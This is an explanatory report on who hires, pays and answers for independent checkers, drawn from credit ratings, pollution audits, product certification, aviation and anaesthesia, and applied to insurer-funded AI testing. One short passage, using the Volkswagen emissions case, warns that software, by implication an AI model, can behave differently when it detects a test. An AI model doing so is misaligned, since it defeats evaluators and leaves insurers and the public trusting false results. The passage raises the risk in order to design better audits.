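Reforms of the rating agencies mostly left issuers paying for their own ratings, just as audit reforms had left companies paying their own auditors. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the agencies to agree that issuers would pay them up front, so that an agency could earn something for its work even if the issuer disliked the rating. Issuers still chose and paid the agencies.

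Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies on whether credit ratings depend on who pays for them. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of bonds backed by pools of other debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with customers, and the difference between their assessments helped predict which ratings the agency would later cut. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

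Together these are fairly good evidence that a rater's hopes of future business affect its ratings. They are weaker evidence that investor-paid agencies are more accurate, because a gap between two ratings does not show which is closer to the truth, and the investor-paid agency might be too pessimistic. Investors also have their own interests, since anyone who holds a bond loses money when its rating falls.

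### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to file a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. A plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity.

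Yet a plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

Duflo, Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

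- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
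- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To check the accuracy of audits under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants that had stayed in it, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of those plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. The auditors had favoured figures just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a wide one. Across all pollutants, they had falsely passed about 29 per cent of readings.

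Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80 per cent. Some cheating continued, as auditors still reported far more readings just under the particle limit than the back-checks found. At least part of the improvement came from firms changing how they reported. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when they worked under the new rules.

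The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much readings vary from plant to plant. Almost all of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' network, describes a 28 per cent cut in "air and water pollutants", which makes the result for air sound better than it was.

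The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded the limit by less than 50 per cent. Accurate audits changed plants' behaviour where the regulator was ready to act on the results.

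#### Four changes at once

The researchers introduced the changes together because there were too few plants to test each one separately, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year after the others. Reported pollution under the new system then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. But this is a comparison over time, so some other change could explain the rise.

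The researchers also argue that most of the changes would have done little alone. Auditors who got a higher fee but no back-checks could keep the money, or return some of it to the plant, and still invent figures. If plants could still choose their auditors, the threat of back-checks would have to outweigh the business that auditors gain from a reputation for leniency. Even if the regulator assigned auditors at random, they would probably still not take samples if the fee was less than the cost of taking them.

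This matters for AI because most proposals adopt only some of the experiment's reforms. Having an insurer pay the tester resembles paying auditors from a central fund, but it does not by itself provide anyone to repeat the tests. The experiment also had no insurer, or anyone else who would have to pay for the harm caused by a missed polluter. It therefore supports taking the choice of checker away from the firm, which a regulator with a levy could do as well as an insurer. The closest thing to an insurer's stake was the auditors' accuracy bonus, but auditors learned within a year how accurate they had been, while an insurer may wait much longer for a claim to reveal that a test was wrong.

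Measurements of some AI dangers are also harder to repeat than measurements of river water. A second laboratory could rerun a thousand questions about leases and compare the number of false answers, but it would find it harder to confirm that a model would never help anyone build a weapon.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call the figures "far from definitive". They also warn that back-checkers might collude with auditors over a longer period. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that officials could not influence the choice, and plants now pay a fixed price. National rules that followed in August 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).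 Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the rules.

### Ronen's financial statement insurance

Soon after Enron, Ronen proposed that insurers should hire the auditors. It is the closest forerunner of insurer-funded AI testing, and would have worked like this:

1. A company asks an insurer to cover its investors against losses from false statements in that year's accounts.
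2. The insurer sends someone to assess the risk, then offers a maximum amount of cover and a premium. The premium includes the cost of the audit.
3. Shareholders vote on whether to buy the maximum, a different amount that the managers recommend, or nothing. The company publishes the offer and the result.
4. The insurer appoints and pays the auditor, though the company may pick from the insurer's approved list.
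5. If the auditor approves the accounts, the insurer must issue the policy. If they turn out to be false, it compensates investors up to the coverage limit.

An auditor would probably work for several of the insurer's customers, so it could lose all of them after one expensive mistake. Andersen had the opposite incentive, because it risked losing fees by being strict.

Publishing the premium would show investors how far an insurer trusts a company's accounts. In an invented example, two similar companies each buy $100 million of cover, and one pays $500,000 while the other pays $2 million. Investors learn that an insurer with its own money at risk considers the second company's accounts much less trustworthy. They will pay less for its shares, which gives its managers a reason to improve the accounts. A formal model by Dontoh and Ronen, in *Financial Statements Insurance*, predicts that investment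 would then flow to the most efficient companies. In practice, the signal would be a little less clear, since an honest company with complicated accounts would also pay more for its audit.

Weil's plan for AI would similarly require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. But investors can respond to a high premium by selling their shares, while the outsiders a frontier model might harm have no such option.

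#### Objections to the plan

Companies could shop for a lenient insurer instead of a lenient auditor. Ronen replies that an insurer which charged too little would have to publish the low premium. Investors would then bid up the shares, and the losses would be larger when the truth came out. That argument seems right for an insurer that knows it is charging too little, but it is less reassuring about one that is careless or that expects problems in the accounts to surface only after the customer has left.

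An insurer might also want to hide an error in accounts it has already covered. Ronen thinks this would usually be foolish, because a serious error tends to surface eventually, and by then more people will have bought shares at the inflated price and be able to sue. Ronen also does not expect auditors to become too cautious, because people who sell shares too cheaply on the basis of overly pessimistic accounts can sue as well.

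Ronen proposes that insurers could handle very large losses by buying financial contracts that pay out if a company's accounts prove false. But an insurer that passes on $90 million of a $100 million risk can lose only $10 million, so it has a tenth of the incentive to pay for a strict audit. The plan then works only if whoever takes on the risk insists on a strict audit. The same is true when an AI insurer passes most of a policy to reinsurers.

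#### Why nobody adopted it

Ronen's article appeared too early to explain why the idea was not adopted, so the reasons have to be inferred. The most obvious obstacle is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which had just given audit committees the job of appointing and paying auditors. An American listed company could not hand that job to an insurer unless the law changed or regulators made an exception. Congress had also chosen its own remedy for Enron by then, so there was less support for a more radical one.

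Someone would also have had to adopt the arrangement first. Managers would have had to ask for something that weakened their influence over the auditor and published an outsider's opinion of their honesty, and companies with something to hide had good reason not to ask. Insurers already sold policies covering directors and auditors against lawsuits, and may not have been eager to promise money directly to investors. Enron's shareholders lost tens of billions of dollars, and Ronen accepts that the insurance would not always cover a loss in full.

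AI insurers have one advantage over Ronen, because in most places the law has not yet settled who hires the checker. That could change quickly. If the new laws on licensed verifiers let developers choose the verifier, as most of the American proposals do, insurers who want to appoint the testers themselves may find, as Ronen did, that the law has already given that choice to someone else.

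## Product certification: electrical goods, cars, ships and medical devices

Product certification has a more mixed record than financial auditing. A manufacturer usually pays the laboratory that tests its goods, much as a company pays its auditor. This arrangement has worked fairly well for electrical goods for a century, but it has sometimes failed badly for ships and medical devices. For cars, American insurers rather than manufacturers pay for the best-known crash ratings.

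The table shows the answers to the five questions for four kinds of certifier as they work now: Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the classification societies that inspect ships, and the notified bodies that approve medical devices for sale in the European Union.

| | UL | IIHS | Classification societies | Notified bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | Manufacturer | Nobody; the institute picks the cars | Shipowner | Manufacturer |
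| Who pays it? | Manufacturer | Car insurers | Shipowner | Manufacturer |
| Who loses money if it is wrong? | Fire and liability insurers; UL if someone sues it | Car insurers | The ship's insurers, up to their limits; rarely the society | Patients; the notified body in some courts |
| Who writes the standard? | Mostly UL | The institute | The societies, alongside international treaties | EU lawmakers and standards bodies |
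| Who sees the report? | Manufacturer; the public sees a list of approved goods | Everyone | Shipowner; insurers can ask for it | Manufacturer and regulators |

### Underwriters Laboratories

At the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, electric wiring ran close to flammable jute and plaster, and fire insurers considered refusing cover. They brought in an engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring, and sold the policies partly because of his inspections. The next year Merrill opened a laboratory above a Chicago fire station. The authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), *Engineering Progress* (2016), says that fire insurers and some makers of electrical equipment funded the laboratory. Brearley's *A Symbol of Safety* (1923), whose copyright UL held, says the equipment and furniture cost about $350.

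#### When and why the funding changed

The insurers' association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, gave UL a large grant in 1903, which paid for a new building. But UL's 1901 charter already let it sign contracts with manufacturers, and from 1906 it supplied labels for goods that passed. For at least a decade, then, insurers and manufacturers both paid UL. The insurers' support ended in 1916 according to *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014), or in 1917 according to UL's own history.

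One reason was that UL no longer needed the money. *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, a company profile, says that manufacturers' testing fees had come to cover its costs. The other reason was lawsuits. UL had got into disputes over wire, fire hose and acetylene equipment, and an official of the insurers' association wrote to Merrill about the need to keep the association out of them. Merrill also wanted UL to be free of what some outsiders saw as the insurers' agenda. AI insurers could face the same legal problem, since a developer that fails a test may sue whoever paid for it.

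Weil argues that UL earned its authority in the decades when it answered to insurers. The dates only partly support this. Manufacturers used 50 million UL labels in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1922, so most of the early growth came after insurers had stopped funding UL. That growth may still have depended on the reputation UL had built with the insurers' money.

#### Whether rigour suffered

Nobody seems to have measured how strict UL was before and after the change. Around 1916, about half of the products that manufacturers submitted passed, which suggests that UL was not selling approvals. UL charged the same testing fee whether a product passed or failed. This reduced the temptation to approve products but did not remove it, because products that passed also brought in fees for labels and factory inspections.

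Insurers also kept considerable influence over UL after they stopped funding it. Councils of outside experts, many of them underwriters, had to approve UL's findings, and council members could not have a commercial interest in the products they reviewed. Three fire-safety associations, including the National Board, were major shareholders.

For later decades the best evidence comes from Ross Cheit, a political scientist who studied safety standards written by UL and other private bodies in the 1970s and 1980s. As Lytton reports, Cheit found that most of the standards were reasonable and that the bad ones were more often too strict than too lax. Some manufacturers complained that UL set high standards to favour their competitors. Cheit also thought UL very reliable at checking that products met its standards, partly because it feared liability if they did not.

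The standards had gaps. UL's standard for wood-burning stoves tested whether a stove would set fire to a nearby wall but did not address creosote, a tar that builds up in chimneys and caused about 60 per cent of the fires linked to these stoves. The federal government was also unwilling to leave product safety to private bodies. *Governing Safety* describes 22 days of hearings that a national commission held between 1968 and 1970, partly on whether voluntary standards protected the public. Congress created a federal product safety agency in 1972.

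UL's worst mistake, its support for asbestos, began while insurers were paying for its work. Its first official test, in 1894, found that a brand of asbestos paper was fireproof, and later work by UL and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. The insurers wanted to know which materials would burn, and asbestos did not. The harm to people's lungs took decades to appear, and fire insurers don't pay for that kind of loss.

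#### Testing Weil's explanation

Weil credits the honesty of the UL mark to buyers who want to protect themselves, and buyers did care about the mark. Brearley describes a 1922 Brooklyn auction where a batch of electrical receptacles sold for ten dollars a hundred after the auctioneer said UL had approved them. When the buyer found out that this was untrue, the auctioneer had to sell them again, and the best offer was four dollars.

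But those bidders were dealers, who cared about the mark because they could resell the goods for more. Fire insurers also made cover conditional on UL-approved building materials, and local governments wrote UL's standards into their building codes. Trout and colleagues say the mark has become a practical test of whether something is insurable. Fires can also spread to neighbours, who have no say in which heater the people next door buy. A building code protects them even if the buyer only wants the cheapest model.

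Weil's explanation is probably right, but it leaves out the insurers. UL's history suggests that insurers can help keep a manufacturer-paid laboratory honest without hiring it, as long as they refuse to accept a weaker certification mark.

#### Checking the factory as well as the sample

A manufacturer could send UL a carefully made sample and then sell something worse. *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints a 1914 speech in which Merrill said that a laboratory test of a sample was "of itself, insufficient". By 1914, 60 per cent of UL's work took place outside its laboratories. Inspectors visited about 1,000 factories, every day if necessary, to compare the output with the original sample. In some industries UL also obtained goods that had been in use for months or years, tested them again, and kept a monthly count of the faults.

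Brearley writes that one manufacturer with twelve plants considered these visits unnecessary because its own rules were stricter than UL's. UL's inspectors then found that none of the company's own inspectors were rejecting defective goods, and it took three years to fix everything.

Shopping around has been less of a problem for UL than for the credit-rating agencies. *Lenny and Goliath*, an article in the trade magazine *In Compliance*, reported that more than ten laboratories had federal approval to certify electrical products for workplaces, but that UL still had at least 80 per cent of the market for appliances. Its competitors often test against UL's standards, so manufacturers can find a lower price or a faster result more easily than an easier test. Meanwhile, UL has become more commercial. It moved its testing into for-profit units in 2012, and investors have been able to buy shares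 in that business since 2024, which is too recent to say much about the effect on rigour.

As evidence that UL's standards save lives, Trout and colleagues cite a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in household wiring. UL published a standard for it in 1996, and the American electrical code required it from 1999. Annual home fires involving electrical failures fell by roughly 27 per cent, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Safety engineers had estimated that the device could prevent half or more of electrical fires, so it may well explain part of the decline. But better wiring and appliances would also have reduced the number of fires, and many older homes lack the device.

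### The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety

Three associations of insurers, whose members sold about 80 per cent of American car insurance, founded the IIHS in 1959. For its first decade it mainly supported other organisations' road-safety work, and then it began its own research. In 1995 it started the crash tests behind its current ratings. A single insurer would have had little reason to pay for tests whose results its competitors could use for free. But as Trout points out, a few large insurers can agree to share the cost much more easily than millions of drivers can.

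For a typical frontal rating, the institute buys the car from a dealer. Engineers put a dummy full of sensors in the driver's seat and crash the car at 40 miles an hour into a barrier that hits only part of its front. They measure how far the wreckage has pushed into the driver's space, the forces on the dummy's head, chest and legs, and how well the seat belt and airbags controlled its movement. They then rate the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and publish the result even if the manufacturer objects. For some older tests, the institute accepts data from manufacturers and repeats a sample of the crashes itself, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

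#### Whether the ratings changed cars

Cars improved quickly after each new test. When the institute began side-impact ratings in 2003, only about one in five vehicles tested got the top rating, but eventually nearly all did. In 2021 it introduced a harder side test with a heavier and faster barrier, and only one of the first 20 small SUVs tested was rated good. Insurers have a reason to keep making the tests harder, because they still pay claims even when every car passes the existing test.

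Some manufacturers also designed for the test. In 2012 the institute introduced a crash test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits the barrier. Four years later it repeated the test on the passenger's side with seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating on that side, and a few manufacturers had visibly strengthened just the driver's side. The institute then began rating the passenger's side too. An AI developer could also design a model for the test, and the model's weaknesses would be harder to see than missing steel in a car.

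The ratings seem to reflect real safety. The institute's researchers found that drivers of cars with a good side rating were 70 per cent less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of cars rated poor, after adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. The institute was assessing its own test. People who choose safer cars may also drive more carefully in ways the researchers could not measure, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

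#### How much credit insurers deserve

Some advocates of insurance for AI cite falls of 80 to 90 per cent in road deaths per mile. In the United States, the rate fell by 78 per cent, from about 5.1 deaths per 100 million miles in 1960 to 1.1 in 2019. But it had already reached 1.7 by 1995, when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began its current crash ratings, so more than four-fifths of the fall cannot be due to those ratings.

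Seat belts, safer roads, drink-driving laws and better emergency medicine all contributed. The federal road-safety agency estimated that vehicle safety technology saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, and that seat belts accounted for more than half of them. Insurers helped get some of these measures adopted. When the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, the insurer State Farm challenged the decision, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified the cancellation. The insurers' share is hard to quantify, but it is certainly far below the full 78 per cent.

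The institute began rating how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians only in 2019, after American pedestrian deaths had been rising for a decade. Car insurers pay when a customer injures a pedestrian, but many states have required only about $25,000 of cover per injured person, so a death may cost the insurer much less than the harm it causes. Tests of how well a car protects its occupants also gave buyers something to look for, whereas few people choose a car for the safety of the people it might hit.

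Weil cites the IIHS as evidence that a tester stays accurate when insurers have money at stake. That seems fair, and the institute's independence from carmakers is an advantage. But it does not sell insurance or decide who may drive, and it cannot make manufacturers fix anything. It influences them mostly by embarrassing them in front of their customers. It is therefore a better precedent for a shared, public testing laboratory than for Weil's plan to have each developer's insurer act as its verifier. Trout and colleagues want insurers to fund a similar body for AI agents to study failures that could affect many policyholders at once.

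### Ship classification societies

Marine insurers set up the first ship register in London in 1760, at Edward Lloyd's coffee house. It graded the condition of hulls and equipment so that an underwriter could price a voyage without inspecting the ship. Shipowners who disliked the grades started a rival register in 1799. The two merged in 1834 as Lloyd's Register. Shipowners, merchants and underwriters ran it together, and it charged owners for its surveys.

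A modern classification society writes rules for hulls and machinery, approves a ship's design, and then surveys the ship regularly, with a thorough inspection about every five years. The owner chooses the society and pays it. Governments often hire the same societies to carry out legally required safety inspections. Standard insurance policies on the ship itself end if it loses its classification, and the mutual insurers that cover most owners' liability for pollution and injuries also require classification.

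The tanker *Erika* had a valid certificate when it broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. It was 24 years old and badly corroded. The Italian classification society RINA, which marine insurers in Genoa had helped to found in 1861, had taken over the ship's classification from a French competitor in 1998. In 2008 a Paris court convicted RINA, the ship's owner, its manager and the oil company Total, which had chartered it. The court found that RINA had been negligent in renewing the certificate. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

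The owner's pollution insurer had less reason to worry about the corrosion than the size of the spill suggests. An international treaty capped the owner's liability, and with it the insurer's, at about €13 million. The French courts eventually put the damages at about €200 million. (An international fund, which companies that receive oil pay for, covered part of the difference.)

Courts have seldom made classification societies pay damages. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping, which had certified the ship, for about $1 billion. Spain lost in 2012, when a New York appeals court found too little evidence that the society had been reckless.

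An earlier British case shows how an owner can put pressure on a surveyor. When the cargo ship *Nicholas H* developed cracks, the surveyor first wanted permanent repairs, but the owner objected. The surveyor let the ship sail with temporary repairs, and it sank within days. In 1995 the House of Lords decided that the surveyor's classification society owed nothing to the owners of the cargo, partly because the system of insurance and liability already divided up such losses.

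Because shipowners were paying the surveyors, some insurers began sending their own. The liability mutuals have inspected selected ships since the 1990s, regardless of their certificates. After the tanker *Erika* sank, the European Union tightened its supervision of the classification societies and gave itself the power to fine them. Port inspectors now publish how often they detain ships certified by each society, which gives owners and insurers some idea of which societies are lax.

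Tankers have become much safer under this system. They spilled more than seven tonnes of oil about 79 times a year in the 1970s and about six times a year in the 2010s. Double hulls and stricter inspections in port probably explain much of the decline. Still, it suggests that owner-paid inspection can work tolerably well when port authorities and insurers also keep checking the ships.

### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

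A manufacturer that wants to sell a risky medical device in the European Union needs a certificate from a notified body, which is usually a private firm that a national government has authorised. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the same faults as a model that its maker had withdrawn, and found a notified body willing to approve it.

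The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing firm. The approved design used medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial kind. French regulators discovered this in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants. A British government review found that the implants were about twice as likely to rupture as other brands, though it found no evidence that the silicone caused cancer. PIP's founder went to prison for fraud.

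TÜV Rheinland had to review PIP's design documents and check its quality system, meaning its procedures for making the implants consistently, but it did not have to test the implants. European law allowed surprise visits but did not clearly require them. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial silicone. An inspector who compared invoices for the approved gel with the number of implants might have noticed that PIP was buying far too little of it.

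#### Who had to pay

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But once it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all necessary steps. The court left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages. Schmitt lost, but in 2020 Germany's highest civil court accepted in another case that a notified body could owe damages to patients. French courts disagreed with one another for years before a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

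PIP also had liability insurance, as French law required. The insurance did not stop the fraud, and it did little for most of the victims, because it covered only harm that occurred in France. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that EU rules against discrimination by nationality did not prohibit this restriction. A law requiring AI developers to buy insurance would need to specify where the cover applies as well as the minimum amount, since a model could harm people in any country.

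#### What the EU changed

In 2013 the European Commission told notified bodies to make surprise visits and check samples. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which took effect in 2021, made this binding for higher-risk devices. A notified body now has to visit without warning at least once every five years and test devices from the production line or the market. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and has to disclose earlier applications that were refused or withdrawn. Governments also reassessed the notified bodies, and many did not qualify or gave up the work.

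The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body. The reforms may make a fraud like PIP's harder to hide, but surprise visits can still be five years apart, which is a long gap. The reforms also slowed approval, and the EU had to extend its deadlines because too few notified bodies were available to recertify all existing devices in time.

### What separates the cases

The PIP case is a serious problem for the idea that a certification mark stays reliable when buyers are the people at risk. Women who chose implants and their surgeons had every reason to want safe ones, but they could not tell what was inside. Buyers can keep a certifier careful only if they find out when it has been careless. The *Erika* fits Weil's explanation better, since it mostly harmed people along the coast who had never dealt with the ship's owner.

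How quickly buyers can tell a lax certifier from a strict one depends largely on how soon faults appear. A bad switch may burn out within weeks, and a popular car will be in enough crashes within a few years to show whether its safety rating was accurate. Corrosion inside a tanker or the wrong silicone in an implant can go unnoticed for years, during which a lax certifier looks just like a strict one and keeps collecting fees.

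The third difference is how the tester gets access to the product. The IIHS buys cars from dealers, and UL's inspectors went to the factories, while TÜV Rheinland saw what PIP had prepared for it. This may matter more than who pays, because manufacturers paid both UL and TÜV Rheinland, but only UL regularly checked the products. Four cases are too few to be sure. PIP was also a deliberate fraud, which is harder to catch than carelessness.

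Some AI products do well on all three counts. A business that uses a voice agent is likely to hear about wrong answers from its own customers, and a tester can call the agent anonymously. An unreleased frontier model does badly on all three, since even the tester can examine only the version the developer provides.

Software can behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that cut their emissions only under laboratory conditions, and the cars passed their emissions tests. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

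## Underwriting in aviation and medicine

The insurers who backed UL and the IIHS paid engineers to test products, but aviation insurers seldom test aircraft. They accept a government certificate for the aircraft and write their own rules about who may fly it. In anaesthesia, malpractice insurers let doctors study their claims files to work out why patients were dying.

### How a policy condition becomes a flying rule

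Old Republic's *Aircraft Insurance Policy* (2017) covers private and business aircraft in Canada. The insurer pays nothing if the pilot is not named in the policy and does not meet the minimum qualifications attached to it. The aircraft must have a certificate of airworthiness from Transport Canada, the national regulator, or a foreign equivalent, and must have had the inspections that the regulations require. The insurer may inspect the owner's property and operations at any reasonable time, and may examine the maintenance records for up to three years after the policy ends.

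The policy does not cover replacing a corroded part, but it does cover the crash if the part breaks in flight. The owner pays for maintenance and the insurer pays for much of the damage that poor maintenance causes, so the insurer has a good reason to insist on inspections.

The minimum qualifications for pilots vary a lot. A policy quoted in *Ranger Insurance Company v. Phillips* required 200 logged hours of flying, while one for a twin-engined Cessna 414 required 3,000. Rough Notes' *The Importance of a Condition* reports that the Cessna's insurer refused a claim because the pilot had too few logged hours, although the owner argued that the pilot's background was more than good enough.

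These conditions are often stricter than the law. An American can get a private pilot's licence with as little as 40 hours of flying, but the Piper Owner Society says that someone buying one of the faster single-engined models probably won't get a quote without an instrument rating, which qualifies a pilot to fly in cloud. Many insurers also want yearly training on the particular aircraft, and Property Insurance Coverage Law's *Aircraft and Marine Insurance Claims* lists missed training as a common mistake. NAFA's *Claims! and Adhering to Policy Language/Pilot Warranties* says that a pilot who obeys every federal rule can still have no cover, and that breaking a rule doesn't always void it.

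In many American states, the insurer can refuse to pay even if the breach of a policy condition had nothing to do with the crash. This makes the condition easy to enforce, because claims staff need only read the logbook. But anyone the aircraft injured can then claim only against the owner, who may not have the money. An AI policy that lapsed when the agent's certificate did would have the same drawback.

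#### Whether the conditions prevent accidents

There is little evidence on how much insurers' conditions improve aviation safety. CSIS asserts that aviation owes more of its everyday discipline to these conditions than to statute, but offers no measurements. A study could compare pilots just above and just below a minimum flight-hours requirement, before and after an insurer introduced it, but nobody seems to have published one. Comparing insured with uninsured pilots would be less informative and wouldn't settle the question, because insurers turn away pilots they consider dangerous.

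Insurers' conditions probably help in private flying, where the legal minimums are low and an owner with a loan on the aircraft can't easily go without insurance. Insurers have less to add at airlines, because regulators already prescribe training, maintenance and rest in detail.

Two US agencies also deserve much of the credit for safer flying. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves designs, licenses pilots and can ground a fleet. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but cannot order them. The law keeps the board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages, so its job stays separate from deciding who should pay. Insurers use the work of both agencies. Better engines, simulators and collision warnings arrived over the same decades, so the insurers' share of the improvement would be very hard to isolate.

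### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

An insurer that requires a certificate of airworthiness depends on whoever certified the aircraft. The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing has had a unit of these employees since 2009. Because Boeing pays them, they are even less independent than the notified bodies that certify medical devices in Europe.

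Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both crashes false readings activated it repeatedly.

An investigation by the US House transportation committee, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had strong commercial reasons to play down MCAS. Airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the new model without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training.

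In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session but did not tell the agency.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of its authorised employees. Of those who replied, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. But the committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected, so having government staff do all the checking would not have fully solved the problem.

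In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that taking back all delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation, but in 2020 it gave the FAA a say in which employees Boeing could appoint to do the work, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them.

#### What the insurers did

Neither the House report nor the official crash investigations describe an insurer examining MCAS before the first accident. An airline's insurer could see that the 737 MAX had a valid certificate, which met the usual condition for coverage, but it had no access to Boeing's simulator results. Boeing's liability insurers were better placed to ask for those results, though there is no public evidence that they did.

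Insurers' inaction between the two 737 MAX crashes is harder to excuse. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Insurers knew by then that a nearly new aircraft had crashed and that regulators had issued an emergency warning about it, yet none publicly withdrew cover. Regulators grounded the fleet after the second crash.

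The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines and extra production costs. Boeing therefore had far more at stake than its insurers, but it still misjudged the danger. To do better, an insurer would have needed its own engineers and a right to see Boeing's test results.

### How anaesthesia became safer

Anaesthetists made up 3 per cent of insured American doctors in the early 1980s but accounted for 11 per cent of the money paid to injured patients (Cheney, 1999, *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project*). Their average premium in 1985 was $18,112 (Medical Economics, *Way lower malpractice rates*).

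By then, doctors owned many of the companies that insured them. They had founded their own insurers after commercial ones left the market or multiplied their prices in the mid-1970s. In *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums*, Sabella (1987) counted 40 of these doctor-founded companies, which together insured more than half of practising physicians.

Harvard's nine teaching hospitals had their own insurer, CRICO. According to *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987), CRICO asked the anaesthetists whether their worst accidents were preventable, and the department set up a committee to find out. The committee drew partly on 13 years of the hospitals' losses, and in 1985 it produced compulsory standards for monitoring patients during operations.

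In October 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted a national version. Eichhorn (2020), in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, describes what it required:

- Qualified staff had to stay in the room throughout. Some anaesthetists had been leaving patients on a ventilator while they took a break.
- An analyser had to measure the oxygen in the gas the patient was breathing, and an alarm had to sound if the ventilator became disconnected.
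- Staff had to measure heart rate and blood pressure at least every five minutes and keep a continuous trace of the heart's electrical activity.

At first, the ASA only encouraged the use of two newer devices, the pulse oximeter and the capnograph, because many hospitals did not have them yet. A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, measures the oxygen in the blood. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, so it quickly shows when a breathing tube has gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe. The ASA made the oximeter compulsory in 1989 and the capnograph later.

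The committees called these rules "standards of care" so that courts would give the rules weight. Eichhorn, who chaired the Harvard committee, writes that a doctor who deliberately ignored them and injured a patient was certain to lose a malpractice case. Doctors therefore had a reason to follow the standards even where the insurer offered no reward.

#### Reading the insurers' files

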